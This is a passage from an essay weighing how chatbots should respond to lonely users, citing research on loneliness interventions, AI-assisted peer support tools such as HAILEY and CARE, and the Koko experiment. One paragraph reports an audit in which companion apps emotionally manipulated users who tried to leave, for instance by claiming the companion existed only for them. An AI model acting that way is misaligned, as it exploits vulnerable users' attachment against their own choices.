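The worry about distress applies almost as much to asking users whether they have someone to talk to. A user with no friends has to answer no, which is painful in much the same way as the reminder. People sometimes say "you should really talk to someone" when they don't want to listen themselves, so the question can also sound like a polite way of ending the conversation, particularly if it comes straight after the user has said something difficult.

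But this is an argument about timing and wording. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo favour some forms of redirecting, since their article with Kang recommends that chatbots refer isolated users to local groups. A chatbot could respond to what the man has said about his father, continue on that subject for as long as he likes, and ask about his sister later. If he says there is nobody, it could accept his answer and not ask again that night. This would still be redirecting, but it would be much less likely to sound like a brush-off. Someone who holds the second view could accept all this and still ask why the chatbot needs to bring up the sister at all.

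### Whether simulated empathy is worth having

One objection is that the chatbot's sympathy is fake. The neuroscientist Anat Perry made an early version of it, and the psychologist Michael Inzlicht says in *The Anti-Anti Approach* (2024) that he and his co-authors wrote their defence of AI empathy largely in reply.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, focus mostly on how a machine's expressions of empathy make people feel, rather than on whether it can empathise. They argue that AI can simulate empathy without the biases that affect people, and that it could improve human welfare despite serious pitfalls. People find it easier to sympathise with some sufferers than others, and they get tired. If the man's colleagues find him dull, they will give him less sympathy than they would give a more charming man whose father was just as ill.

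The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues fit this approach, since people who knew they were talking to a chatbot still felt heard. They don't show that feeling heard is all people want from empathy. Someone might feel comforted and still wish, on reflection, that the comfort had come from somebody who cared. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, one 23-year-old woman said she "felt like a loser" and rather empty after turning to ChatGPT, while a 25-year-old compared it to a close friend.

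The main reply to Inzlicht and his co-authors applies whether or not the empathy is real. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* accepts that chatbots have real advantages, since asking a person for empathy is often an imposition and often brings unwelcome advice. The paper predicts that people will therefore stop asking each other for empathy and then stop giving it, although human kindness depends on the exchange. Each person's choice could be sensible, as when the man spares his sister a late call and she does the same for him in the middle of her divorce, but the result could still be bad for everyone.

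The opposite of that prediction could also happen. Siddals and colleagues' interviewees more often said that a chatbot had helped them connect with people than that it was better than human company, and one 60-year-old man said it had made him less inhibited about opening up. People may also be better company when they aren't always asking for comfort. Inzlicht and Cameron, in *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, call themselves cautious optimists and want the evidence to be considered fairly before anyone raises an alarm.

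### Why short-term relief should be enough

Defenders of the second view still have to explain why relief that is gone by the next day should be enough. One reason is that we don't usually expect comfort to last. A good phone call can improve an evening and change nothing else, and we don't think it was pointless. In De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment, a chat with another person helped about as much as a chat with the AI, and there is no reason to think it helped for longer. One night of relief can also matter a great deal to someone in a really bad state. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. They can't know what would have happened without it, but their reports are hard to dismiss.

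But the benefits of phone calls tend to accumulate. If the man rings his sister every Sunday, each call may cheer him up only until Monday, but after a year she knows about his job and his father, and she has probably started ringing him. A year with a chatbot could give him a habit he enjoys and an attachment to a product that its maker can change or withdraw.

The maker may also have reasons to deepen that attachment. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as telling the user that the companion existed only for them. He thinks designers should remove such tactics and keep the warmth and constant availability. A defender of chatbot support can agree, because the comfort doesn't depend on making users feel guilty about logging off.

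A harder objection is that nightly relief might weaken the urge to seek social connection, which De Freitas and colleagues themselves say loneliness creates. Defenders of bridging make the same objection to coping skills. It matters least for someone who has been lonely for years and has nobody within reach, because the urge has had plenty of time to lead to connection and has mostly just hurt. That person loses little by getting relief, so the second view is most convincing in this case. The man in the new city has more to lose because he has a sister, some colleagues and a football team. A chat at seven in the evening could replace a call to one of them, though a chat at half past one in the morning probably wouldn't.

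## The third view: teach coping skills and leave relationships to the user

On the third view, the chatbot should help the man with the thought that keeps him awake and let him decide whether to ring his sister. The autonomy argument for this view is that his relationships are his own business, even if he would be better off with more of them. The effectiveness argument is that a lonely person may gain more from changing how he thinks about people than from a push toward them. The two arguments don't combine well, because anyone who relies on effectiveness already agrees that human ties are the goal and disagrees with supporters of bridging only about how to get there.

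### Whose business the sister is

Adults can choose whom to be close to, usually without having to explain why. The man may have stopped phoning his sister because he was busy, or because every call ends with her telling him to move back home. The chatbot doesn't have that information. He wanted help with a bad night, and a chatbot that starts trying to improve his family life is doing something he didn't ask for. Philosophers call this paternalism, which roughly means interfering with someone's choices for their own good.

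A friend might also tell him to call his sister, and few people would object. But the friend may well know her and will probably hear about it if the call goes badly. If the developer of a chatbot as widely used as ChatGPT decided that a good life includes regular contact with family, the same advice would reach people with loving families and people who left theirs for good reasons, and the mistakes would all push people toward contact with their families. Nobody gave the developer that power, and most users wouldn't notice the developer using it.

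Teaching coping skills also affects the user's relationships. When a chatbot asks the man what evidence he has that his sister would mind a call, it influences his beliefs about her, and he may phone her as a result. This could even be more intrusive than suggesting the call, since he can easily turn down a suggestion but would find it harder to notice that a series of questions was leading him to a conclusion. A defender can reply that the man is free to conclude that his sister really is difficult, which is a good answer as long as the developer hasn't built in a preferred conclusion.

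### A request, a refusal and a silence

What the autonomy argument rules out depends on what the user has said. If a woman asks a chatbot to help her make friends, respecting her autonomy means helping her find people, not offering her breathing exercises. But the chatbot should help only with the kind of relationship she asked about. If she wants someone to go climbing with, it shouldn't bring up her estranged mother.

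A user who says he wants to be left alone may mean it, as the retired woman with two regular contacts might. Or he may want company but have stopped trying because he expects people to turn him down. The chatbot can't tell which from the statement alone, so it could reasonably ask once. But if it treats his wish for solitude as a symptom whatever he answers, he has no way to refuse being steered toward other people.

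The hardest case is a user who never brings up relationships, such as a student who talks to a chatbot about her exams every evening and doesn't mention anyone else. Under the autonomy argument, it seems the chatbot should stick to exams.

Defenders of bridging reply that a chatbot also affects her social life when it says nothing about her relationships. The hour she spends with it is an hour she could have spent in the kitchen with her flatmates. If she later says they ignored her, a sympathetic answer may strengthen that belief, while asking what they actually did may make her less sure of it. The trial of flattering chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues also suggests that a chatbot's manner can matter even when it isn't directing users toward other people.

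This reply rebuts the claim that silence is neutral, but it doesn't show that developers may choose how to influence users. If a chatbot can't avoid affecting people's friendships, a developer could try to affect them for the better, or could try to affect them as little as possible and ask users what they want. Asking "Is there anyone you'd like to tell about this?" leaves the decision to the student, but asking again every week after she has said no does not. A developer could go further and require the user's consent before any redirecting. So the autonomy argument is strong against persistent, uninvited steering, but much weaker against a single question.

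### How loneliness can keep itself going

The effectiveness argument rests largely on a theory associated with the psychologist John Cacioppo, who compared loneliness to hunger. It is an unpleasant signal that prompts people to look for company, and it usually passes once they find some. If their attempts fail and the feeling lasts, a cycle can set in, which *All the Lonely People*, a review of research on loneliness and work, describes roughly as follows:

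1. The lonely person becomes watchful for signs of rejection.
2. They come to expect that people will treat them badly.
3. They withdraw, or act defensively.
4. Their isolation deepens, which seems to prove them right.

For example, a colleague might glance at her phone at lunch while the man is telling a story. He decides she is bored, cuts the story short and eats at his desk the next day. After a week of this, his colleagues assume he prefers to eat alone and stop asking him, and he concludes that they never liked him much.

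*A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reviews some of the evidence for this. In one study, 134 students reported on their mood and their interactions at nine random moments a day for a week. Lonelier students had more negative interactions. Across all the students, a bad interaction predicted a worse mood afterwards, and a worse mood predicted a worse interaction. In another study, when researchers used hypnosis to make people feel lonelier, they also became shyer, more anxious and angrier, and felt less supported. This suggests that loneliness itself changes how people see their relationships, although hypnotised people may partly be playing along.

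The evidence for the first step of the cycle is weaker. *Loneliness is not associated with attention interference of negative social information* reports four studies that found no link between loneliness and how much negative social information disrupted people's attention. Lonely people might still interpret someone's glance at a phone more negatively once they have seen it. Watchfulness also isn't always harmful. According to *Loneliness and socioemotional memory*, lonely people can be better at recognising sad and fearful faces, which may help them reconnect before watchfulness turns into avoidance.

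If the theory is broadly right, redirecting could fail or backfire. A man who joins a walking club expecting to be unwelcome may find plenty of signs that he is. Many lonely people also have company already. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a UK study of about 4,500 people who were lonely or socially isolated, of whom only around 9% were both. The other lonely people weren't necessarily misreading their friends, since someone can see eight people a week and be right that none of them is close.

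### Which programmes reduce loneliness most

Masi and colleagues tested the theory by comparing four kinds of programme. One kind tried to change how lonely people think about others, mostly with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to treat a thought such as "they don't want me here" as a guess to check. The others taught social skills, provided regular support or companionship, or created opportunities for contact. The researchers found 50 studies and relied mainly on the 20 that had assigned people to groups at random.

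Fifteen years later, *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2026) pooled 280 studies, including 122 randomised trials. Danvers gives its results for four similar categories in *The Best Interventions for Reducing Loneliness*. The table shows how much loneliness fell relative to comparison groups, in standard deviations, with the number of studies in brackets.

| What the programme worked on | Masi and colleagues, 2011 | The 2026 review |
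|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about other people (in 2026, psychological methods generally) | 0.60 (4) | 0.59 (48) |
| Social skills | −0.02 (2) | 0.42 (24) |
| Regular support or companionship | 0.16 (12) | 0.32 (36) |
| Opportunities for contact | 0.06 (2) | 0.46 (22) |

Psychological programmes were the most effective in both the 2011 and 2026 reviews, but by much less in 2026. In 2011, teaching social skills and creating opportunities for contact appeared to do nothing. In 2026 both helped, and the range of plausible values for contact (0.20 to 0.72) overlaps heavily with the range for psychological programmes (0.41 to 0.77). Only support and companionship did clearly worse than the rest.

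The 2011 ranking was fragile because it depended on so few trials. One of the two trials of contact involved 93 residents of supported housing and nursing homes and gave one group lessons in email and the internet, so it is weak evidence about walking clubs. The four trials on thinking had about 350 participants in total, 200 of whom were US Navy recruits with signs of depression or stress. The recruits met weekly for nine weeks to practise coping, question distorted thoughts and build a sense of belonging. Loneliness fell by 0.36, much less than the average for the four trials. Company alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because comparison groups also met weekly, to discuss topics like swimming and hygiene.

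The other three trials look worse. Birken, Ikhtabi and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies*, rated all three at high risk of bias. In one, everyone became less lonely, including people on the waiting list, and the groups did not differ. Another tested reminiscence therapy, which Birken and colleagues don't count as CBT, in a Taiwanese nursing home.

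Even the average effect across all 20 randomised trials was small. Masi and colleagues calculated that a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would lower someone's score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which runs from 20 to 80, from about 41 to 39.6. Healthy older people living at home averaged 31.5.

Other recent reviews give the ranking mixed support:

- Zeas-Sigüenza, Voldstad and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge*, found a fall of 0.73 for CBT and 0.12 for social support, but the difference just missed statistical significance. When they corrected for small unfavourable studies that had probably gone unpublished, the average effect of all programmes shrank to 0.14, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.
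- Blodgett, Tiley and colleagues (2025), in *What works to reduce loneliness*, put psychological programmes ahead when they compared people before and after. Against control groups the order reversed slightly, with 0.64 for psychological programmes (not significant) and 0.69 for social interaction.
- Birken and colleagues pooled seven trials of CBT and found a fall of 0.46, with individual results anywhere from 0.03 to 0.99. They didn't rate any of the 22 trials in their review as having a low risk of bias.
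- *The effectiveness of remote delivered intervention for loneliness reduction in older adults* used the same four categories as Masi and colleagues and got much the same order, with 1.04 for changing thoughts and 0.13 for opportunities for contact.

CBT is a reasonable first choice for reducing loneliness, and befriending schemes seem to do less. The evidence has not supported the stronger claim that contact hardly helps until people change how they think. The 2026 review rates confidence in its estimates as low or very low. The reviews also disagree about whether the benefits last. Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues found no significant effect at follow-up, while the 2026 review found effects one to six months later about as large as the early ones.

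Comparing averages from different trials is also a poor way to choose between methods, since the participants differ too. Birken and colleagues describe a trial that made a more direct comparison. Housebound older adults in the US had video sessions with a coach, who helped them plan rewarding activities and social contact, or with a friendly visitor. Those with the coach ended up less lonely and more satisfied with the support in their lives. Birken and colleagues consider this weak evidence, but it counts somewhat against the second view, because the friendly visitor offered much the same thing as a chatbot that only keeps people company.

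### Less loneliness or more ties

Nearly all these figures measure loneliness, but the effectiveness argument also needs evidence about relationships. People can become less lonely because they make a friend, because they judge their existing friends more kindly, or because they stop hoping for much. Only the first adds a relationship, though the second may well improve one. *Interventions Associated With Reduced Loneliness and Social Isolation in Older Adults* found one trial of therapy in the community that measured social support, which rose by 0.41, and another that measured isolation, which showed no clear change. These two trials are very little evidence that changing thoughts is the best route to human ties.

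CBT for loneliness also involves more contact with people than "coping skills" suggests. Birken and colleagues report that its designers expect it to work by reducing avoidance and promoting social engagement, as well as by re-examining thoughts. Cacioppo himself, in UChicago Medicine's *Meet the newest health risk*, wanted programmes to change how lonely people "perceive, think about, and act toward other people". A therapist might ask the man to predict what will happen if he joins his colleagues for lunch, then have him join them to test the prediction.

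The setting may also matter. Danvers reports that in the 2026 review loneliness fell by 0.59 in group programmes and by 0.31 in individual ones. Group members may have learned from one another, or just enjoyed the company. A chatbot teaching one person is closer to the individual programmes, so the headline figures for psychological methods may overstate how much it would help.

Either view could include teaching someone how to start a conversation. Someone who favours coping skills would teach it if the man said that lunches made him anxious, and someone who favours bridging might suggest it before he asked, but the lesson would be the same, including any rehearsal with the chatbot. An app called Nod already combines the two approaches. It gives first-year university students CBT exercises along with challenges to reach out to other people (Vazquez Alvarez, Mirza and colleagues, 2024, *Social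 connection interventions and depression in young adults*). In a four-week pilot with 221 students, it reduced loneliness no more than being on the waiting list did. Birken and colleagues point to the short follow-up and to students' lack of engagement with the app, so the trial may be better evidence of how hard it is to get students to use such an app than of whether the skills help.

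## The fourth view: AI should assist human supporters instead of replacing them

People who hold the fourth view would have the AI help the volunteer who picks up the man's message at half past one. She may be kind and still not know what to write. She has no training, and she worries that a clumsy sentence will make his night worse. The AI would help her decide what to write, and the man would still be talking to a person.

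The argument combines the first view's claim that people need people with the claim that there aren't enough good helpers. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, note that most countries have fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people. Platforms such as TalkLife, where people post about their troubles and other users answer, reach far more people, but most of those who answer have no training, and highly empathic exchanges are rare. Many other users never answer. Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PeerPen*, interviewed 15 members of online mental health communities. The eight who mostly just read said they held back because writing supportive replies made them uncomfortable. If AI made replying easier, there could be more supporters as well as better ones.

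AI's skill with wording is another reason to have it assist human supporters. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) cites blind comparisons in which readers judged AI replies more empathic than the average human's. It also cites studies in which people felt less heard once they learned that a message came from AI. If both findings hold, it makes sense for AI to help with the wording and for a person to send the message.

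The volunteer may benefit too, if giving support is as good for the giver as the studies of close friends suggested. When the man talks to a chatbot instead, nobody has the chance to benefit from supporting him.

A defender of bridging will object that the volunteer is a stranger who may answer once and never hear from the user again, so the contact may not lead to a relationship. In the first experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, chatting with a stranger eased loneliness about as much as chatting with an AI. The fourth view therefore holds up only if contact with a human peer does some good beyond one evening's relief.

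### How HAILEY edits a draft

The best-known tool of this kind is HAILEY, which Sharma and colleagues tested with TalkLife users in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It works like this:

1. The supporter reads a post and starts writing a reply. A prompt above the text box offers help.
2. If she clicks on it, HAILEY processes the post together with her draft, which can be empty.
3. A language model proposes edits to the draft. Some are new sentences to insert, and others replace a sentence she has written.
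4. She can accept an edit with one click, put the idea in her own words, ignore it, or ask for different suggestions.
5. She edits further if she likes, and sends the reply when she is happy with it.

The model derives from GPT-2, an early language model that is small by today's standards. During training, the researchers rewarded it for making replies more empathic while keeping them fluent, coherent and specific to the post.

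In the researchers' own example, someone posts that their job is getting more stressful every day. The supporter drafts "Don't worry! I'm there for you." HAILEY suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. If she accepts both, the reply becomes:

> It must be a real struggle! I'm there for you. Have you tried talking to your boss?

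The replacement is a clear improvement because it acknowledges the feeling, whereas "Don't worry!" dismisses it. The added question is more doubtful, since it sounds like unsolicited advice and the person may have already tried talking to the boss. The system is designed to let the supporter accept one edit and reject the other.

If she asks for alternatives, HAILEY might suggest a line about knowing how hard things can be at work, which would be untrue if she has never had a job. Some participants complained that the suggestions kept assuming they had been through the same thing as the person they were answering.

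### What the HAILEY trial found

Sharma and colleagues recruited 300 TalkLife users and randomly gave 139 of them access to HAILEY. Everyone had a short lesson on empathy, then wrote replies to ten real posts on a separate site. The researchers left out posts about suicide and self-harm.

To measure empathy, the researchers had fifty other TalkLife users compare pairs of replies to the same post. These users preferred the HAILEY group's reply 46.9% of the time and the other group's reply 37.4% of the time, and saw no difference in the rest. A classifier also scored the empathy of every reply from 0 to 6.

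| Supporters | Average score without HAILEY | Average score with HAILEY |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| Those who found writing replies hard | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| Those who did not | 1.60 | 1.79 |

The overall gain of 19.6% is only 0.29 points on a six-point scale. Existing TalkLife replies to the same posts scored 1.11, and participants without HAILEY beat that by 0.37 points, which is more than HAILEY added. Some of that difference probably came from the lesson on empathy and some from the kind of person who volunteers for such a study, and the trial can't separate the two. Still, the result suggests comparing any writing tool with a few minutes of teaching. The classifier also favors HAILEY, since the researchers had trained HAILEY to raise empathy as that scale defines it. The human raters are a better check, and they saw a modest advantage.

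The most encouraging result is that people who found the task hard nearly caught up with everyone else when they used HAILEY. But participants reported difficulty only after writing, so HAILEY may have changed who found the task hard, in which case the people in the second row of the table are not quite comparable. A cleaner comparison uses the 95 participants who said at the start that they had no experience of online peer support. Their scores were 33.7% higher with HAILEY, compared with 12.5% for experienced supporters. The researchers ran both analyses after the fact.

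Language models have since become good enough to write the whole reply, so designers of later tools have had to decide how much to leave to the supporter. PeerPen, which Kim and colleagues built inside a copy of Reddit's interface, has one button that drafts a complete reply and another that, much like HAILEY, suggests insertions and replacements. Its model learned from replies on r/SuicideWatch and the community's votes on them. People who wrote first and then asked for suggestions tended to feel that the reply was theirs. One participant who started from a generated draft said he felt he was mostly editing the AI's work, and would rather have written something himself and had PeerPen tidy it up.

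Supporters' approval does not prove that a suggestion is good. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) reports misalignments between experts and 12 trained peer supporters who chatted with a simulated client while a language model suggested replies.

AI could also help supporters with tasks other than conversation. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) comes from a partnership with Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey, a statewide organisation whose staff have recovered from troubles like those of the people they help. Peer specialists there help people find resources and decide which steps to take, and they often have to multitask without clear roles or enough technology training. A tool that looked up which housing service has places this week could save them time without writing their replies for them. This may be the easiest version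 of the fourth view to defend, although it doesn't help a volunteer who can't think of what to write.

### Training supporters before they reply

AI can help supporters practise before a real conversation instead of suggesting words during it. *Helping the Helper* (Hsu, Shah and Yang, 2023) introduced CARE, a tool that suggests counselling strategies and example replies during practice chats. CARE is built around motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change.

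A later version of CARE pairs simulated patients with feedback. Experienced counsellors wrote the patients, who include a man who is lonely over the holidays and a veteran trying to see his children again. Their instructions make them doubt encouragement and open up slowly. The trainee sees feedback only after sending a reply. It includes the AI's assessment of what was good or weak about the reply, the reasons, and a suggested rewording.

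Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, tested this version with 94 novices, most of whom had studied some psychology, social work or nursing. Each had a ten-minute chat with one simulated patient, practised for twenty minutes with a second, and had another ten-minute chat with a third. Half, chosen at random, received feedback during the practice.

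Practice without feedback helped little and may have done harm. The share of replies showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points among people who only practised and rose by 5.4 points among those who also got feedback. The rise was not statistically significant, but the 15-point gap between the groups was. The feedback group also asked more good questions and got better at reflecting back what the patient had said. The only improvement with practice alone was that people made fewer inappropriate suggestions.

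Louie and colleagues attribute this to the simulated patients' behaviour. The patients pushed back whenever a trainee suggested something, so trainees learned to suggest less. But the patients reacted in much the same way to warm and cold replies, so trainees who had no other feedback gradually stopped trying to be warm. This explanation is plausible, and reacting that way would be a serious flaw in a practice partner. The fall in empathy may be partly an artefact, since the last patient was a different character from the first and may have invited less empathy. That would affect both groups equally, so the gap between them is more reliable than the fall.

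People who only practised also became more confident in their listening skills while their empathy fell. Afterwards, 48% of them said they had used suggestions well, compared with 14% of the feedback group. This is a reason for support lines not to judge a training tool by how confident their volunteers feel.

Kumar and colleagues ran a much larger trial with 968 US adults, who weren't training to be counsellors. Each had three four-minute text conversations with an AI playing a person in trouble, such as someone who had just lost a job. Between conversations, participants either got nothing, watched two videos lasting 92 seconds in total, got personal feedback from an AI coach, or got both the videos and the feedback. Language models then scored the conversations. Asking the person to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding raised the score, while unsolicited advice, dismissiveness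 and turning the talk to oneself lowered it.

Compared with no training, the videos raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98, and both together by 1.26. A minute and a half of video therefore produced more than half the coach's gain. Most people's improvement was too small to rule out chance variation in their scores. Only 21.6% of those with the coach improved by more than chance variation could explain, against 9.0% with the videos and 2.9% with neither. The last figure fits the CARE trial, since people who simply had three conversations in a row barely improved.

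The coach raised scores by an average of 2.9 points on a scale of roughly 24. In a separate test, people read pairs of conversations and picked the more empathic one. Kumar and colleagues estimate that a reader would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the model they fitted to those choices implies a figure nearer 58%.

Their other finding, perhaps the best argument for training, is that how empathic people said they were had almost no relation to how empathic their messages were. After their conversations, 87% said they had clearly shown understanding, while the language models rated only 9% as having done so. Those ratings may be too strict, and they are no substitute for the judgment of a person in distress. But if anything like this gap exists among volunteers, many of them care a good deal and don't realize that their messages fail to show it.

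### A chatbot between two people who know each other

The man's sister could use some help too. So far the software has stood behind a stranger, but it can also join a conversation between two people who are already close. Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *REMINI*, built a chatbot that sits in a Telegram group chat with two friends, partners or relatives and helps them go over good memories they share. It takes them through five stages:

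1. It asks how they are and how they met.
2. Each of them writes down a happy memory they share, and they read each other's account.
3. It asks for details, such as where they were, who was there and how it felt.
4. It asks what the memory means to them.
5. It sums up the conversation and invites them to thank each other.

Remini is designed to get an answer from both people before it moves on, so that one person doesn't do all the sharing. It responds only when one of them mentions it or presses a button, and the pair can talk for as long as they like without it.

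The researchers recruited 24 pairs of people aged 18 to 33. Half the pairs used Remini. The others used a simpler chatbot that did the warm-up, invited them to share a memory, and then rarely intervened.

| Measure | Remini | Simpler chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mood (10 to 50), before and after | 32.7 → 41.6 | 31.0 → 35.5 |
| Relationship quality (6 to 42), before and after | 37 → 39 | 35 → 36.5 |
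| Closeness (1 to 7), before and after | 5 → 6 | 4.5 → 5 |
| Feeling emotionally in step (6 to 42), after | 33.7 | 28.8 |
| Feeling that the other person understood and cared (4 to 28), after | 26 | 24 |

People's mood improved more with Remini than with a simpler chatbot, and they felt more in step with the other person and better understood. Relationship quality and closeness rose in both groups, but neither rose significantly more with Remini. Pairs who used Remini also reminisced for longer, a median of 57 minutes against 30, so some of its advantage may come from the extra time together. No pair reminisced without a chatbot, so it's possible that an hour on the phone would have helped as much.

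This design solves a problem for bridging that a private chatbot can't, because Remini reads what both the man and his sister write. One participant said that hearing her friend's version made her "think of that memory through her eyes", which is hard to do when only one person is in the chat. But the sister has to agree to spend an hour in a group chat with a bot. The pairs in the study had signed up together and were already fairly close, whereas the man hasn't phoned his sister since he moved.

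Having a chatbot in the conversation may also suit happy memories better than hard news. One participant admitted leaving out the troubles of a trip because they didn't want to share them with a third party, even a chatbot. The bot should probably leave the conversation if the man needs to tell his sister how frightened he is about their father.

### When the reader learns that AI helped

A well-known and often misunderstood test of AI-assisted support took place on Koko, a service where people in distress get messages from other users. In October 2022, Koko let the users writing those messages draft them with GPT-3, then edit, send or reject each draft. About 4,000 people took part, and the test produced 30,000 messages.

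The following January, Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the results on Twitter. Recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and response times had halved to well under a minute. Even so, Koko had stopped the test after a few days. Morris added that once people learned a machine had co-created the messages, "it didn't work". Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived vulnerable people, who felt cheated when they found out.

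In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris says the "people" were himself and his team. He says Koko had told users about the bot when they joined and labeled each assisted message as "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He and his colleagues ended the test because the messages felt "kind of sterile" to them.

If Morris is right, recipients liked messages that carried an AI label, and the people who found them hollow were staff. The staff had presumably read a great many of these messages, which makes a formula easier to notice. The ratings are weak evidence, though, because supporters seem to have chosen when to use the bot, and recipients may have been rating the speed of the reply as much as its wording.

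The ethical criticism holds up better than the story of betrayal. Koko ran the test without review by an ethics board. The medical ethicist Art Caplan, in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, called it a perfect way to set back the use of AI in mental health. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, most of Koko's users are adolescents, and Morris considered the test exempt from informed consent. Readers can learn from a note who wrote a message without being asked whether they want to be in an experiment.

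Controlled studies mostly find that people think less of writers who disclose AI help. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025) asked 261 people to judge writers before and after learning how much AI had helped them. Readers found the writers less caring and less trustworthy afterwards, especially in personal messages, though readers who knew more about AI minded less. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) suggests that this happens because the effort of putting sympathy into one's own words shows that the feeling is real. A reader who knows that AI helped can no longer tell whether the sender felt anything.

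Effort can't be the whole explanation. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants chose the human even though they thought the AI replies showed more effort than the human ones and felt more heard when they saw more effort.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, players in a trust game read messages from other players and decided how far to trust them. Neither AI help with the messages nor telling players about it made much difference. But a trust game tests whether someone will keep a bargain, and the man wants to know whether the volunteer cares about him. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, some of 219 pairs of people received automatic reply suggestions. People thought badly of AI use, yet using the suggestions improved how partners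 saw each other, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The people Kim and colleagues interviewed expected disclosure to matter a great deal in a crisis. A community moderator thought that someone who posted about suicide and got an AI-assisted reply might feel worse than if nobody had answered, because it would seem that the supporter couldn't be bothered to write. Others worried that if members know the tool exists, they may start to doubt replies that a person wrote without help. Kim and colleagues call this "authorship spillover", and better suggestions would not prevent it. These are predictions by 15 people, mostly under 25, about how others would react, and they would need to be tested.

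One interviewee said she would use the tool to answer an anonymous stranger but not someone she knew. That should worry defenders of bridging too, since they commonly propose that a chatbot help the man write to his sister. If she recognizes the chatbot's style, she could conclude that he didn't think she was worth ten minutes of his own effort. The chatbot would avoid most of this problem by asking him what he wants to tell her and letting him write the message himself.

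Training avoids it too. A volunteer who practised with an AI last month and writes her own reply tonight has nothing to disclose.

### Leaning on the suggestions, and sounding alike

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of over-reliance on HAILEY and found few. Only 2.6% of the participants they classified asked for help with every post and always used it, while 22.4% never asked. But they measured how often people used the tool, not how well people wrote without it. About 70% said they felt more confident after the study, though the CARE trial shows that feeling more confident can mean little. To find out whether supporters come to depend on HAILEY, researchers would have to take it away after a month and compare their replies with those of supporters who never had it.

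Louie and colleagues cite studies in which live suggestions distracted learners and encouraged over-reliance, sometimes leaving them worse off when the help stopped. CARE therefore withholds its feedback until the trainee has sent a reply, much as the pyramid tutor let the child try first. HAILEY does not reduce its help as a supporter responds to more posts.

Supporters might pay less attention to the person they are helping, as well as lose skill. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees liked PeerPen and felt more willing to reply with it, but feared that it took away the step of asking herself how she would want to be treated in the other person's position. If writing to someone is partly a way of thinking about them, a tool that reduces the writing may also reduce the thinking. The tool could also have the opposite effect, because a supporter frozen by fear of saying the wrong thing might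 think about the person more once the fear is gone.

Another interviewee predicted that replies would become monotonous if everyone on Reddit had the same tool. Kumar and colleagues tested for this among people they had coached. They scored how much each message differed in meaning from the most similar message by anyone else in the same situation, with higher scores meaning more distinctive messages. Human conversations picked at random averaged about 0.44, and conversations in which AI models played the supporter averaged between 0.18 and 0.20. Coaching alone did not significantly lower the scores, but coaching plus videos lowered them slightly by the third conversation. People copied a full phrase the coach had recommended in about 1% of conversations, although they often picked up fragments such as "it sounds like".

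Coached people, then, still sound like themselves. But the people in that trial wrote every word on their own, so the result is only weak evidence about HAILEY or PeerPen. Someone who clicks "Replace" sends the model's sentence, and those sentences can be very similar to each other, as the AI conversations show.

### Whether the person in distress is better off

The people who wrote the posts in the HAILEY trial never saw the replies. Sharma and colleagues explain that asking people in distress to rate replies carries ethical risks, and argue that empathy in a message is a reasonable stand-in because research on therapy links it to better outcomes. They also note that in earlier work, higher scores on their empathy scale were associated with more "likes" from the person seeking support, and with supporters and seekers forming relationships. The link to relationships would matter a lot for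 bridging, but it is only a correlation, and people may write more warmly to someone they already get on with.

The other studies also provide little evidence about people like the man at half past one. The trainees in both training trials talked to software. Kim and colleagues' participants posted their replies on an imitation of Reddit that no distressed person was reading. Jiang and colleagues questioned both people in each conversation, but neither had come for help. Koko's test included people who had come for help, but the only thing Morris reported about them was how they rated the messages.

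A more empathic reply might not be what the person needed, either. Some HAILEY participants pointed out that people sometimes want practical steps instead. For example, a volunteer who has learned to validate feelings and hold back advice would not be much help to someone trying to get out of a lease.

The claim that AI would increase the number of supporters has been tested even less than the claim that it would make them better. Several of the habitual readers Kim and colleagues interviewed said PeerPen made them more willing to reply, but they said so in a paid study with the researcher on the call. The closest thing to evidence from a working service is the halved response time at Koko. Faster replies let the same number of volunteers answer more people, which could determine whether the man gets any answer at half past one in the morning.

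## Does chatbot use take the place of contact with people?

Much of the case for bridging depends on displacement, where chatbot use replaces contact with people that would otherwise have happened. If the man in the new city would have phoned his sister without the chatbot, then the chatbot already affects their relationship, and its designer has a reason to care how. If he would have lain awake or watched television instead, the chatbot has not displaced any contact with her.

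Researchers can't easily measure whether chatbot use displaces contact with people, because they can't observe what a user would have done without the chatbot. They have repeatedly found that people who use chatbots heavily, or for company, tend to be lonelier than people who don't.

### Four explanations of the same pattern

- Chatbot use makes people lonelier. The man chats for an hour after dinner, which is when he used to ring people.
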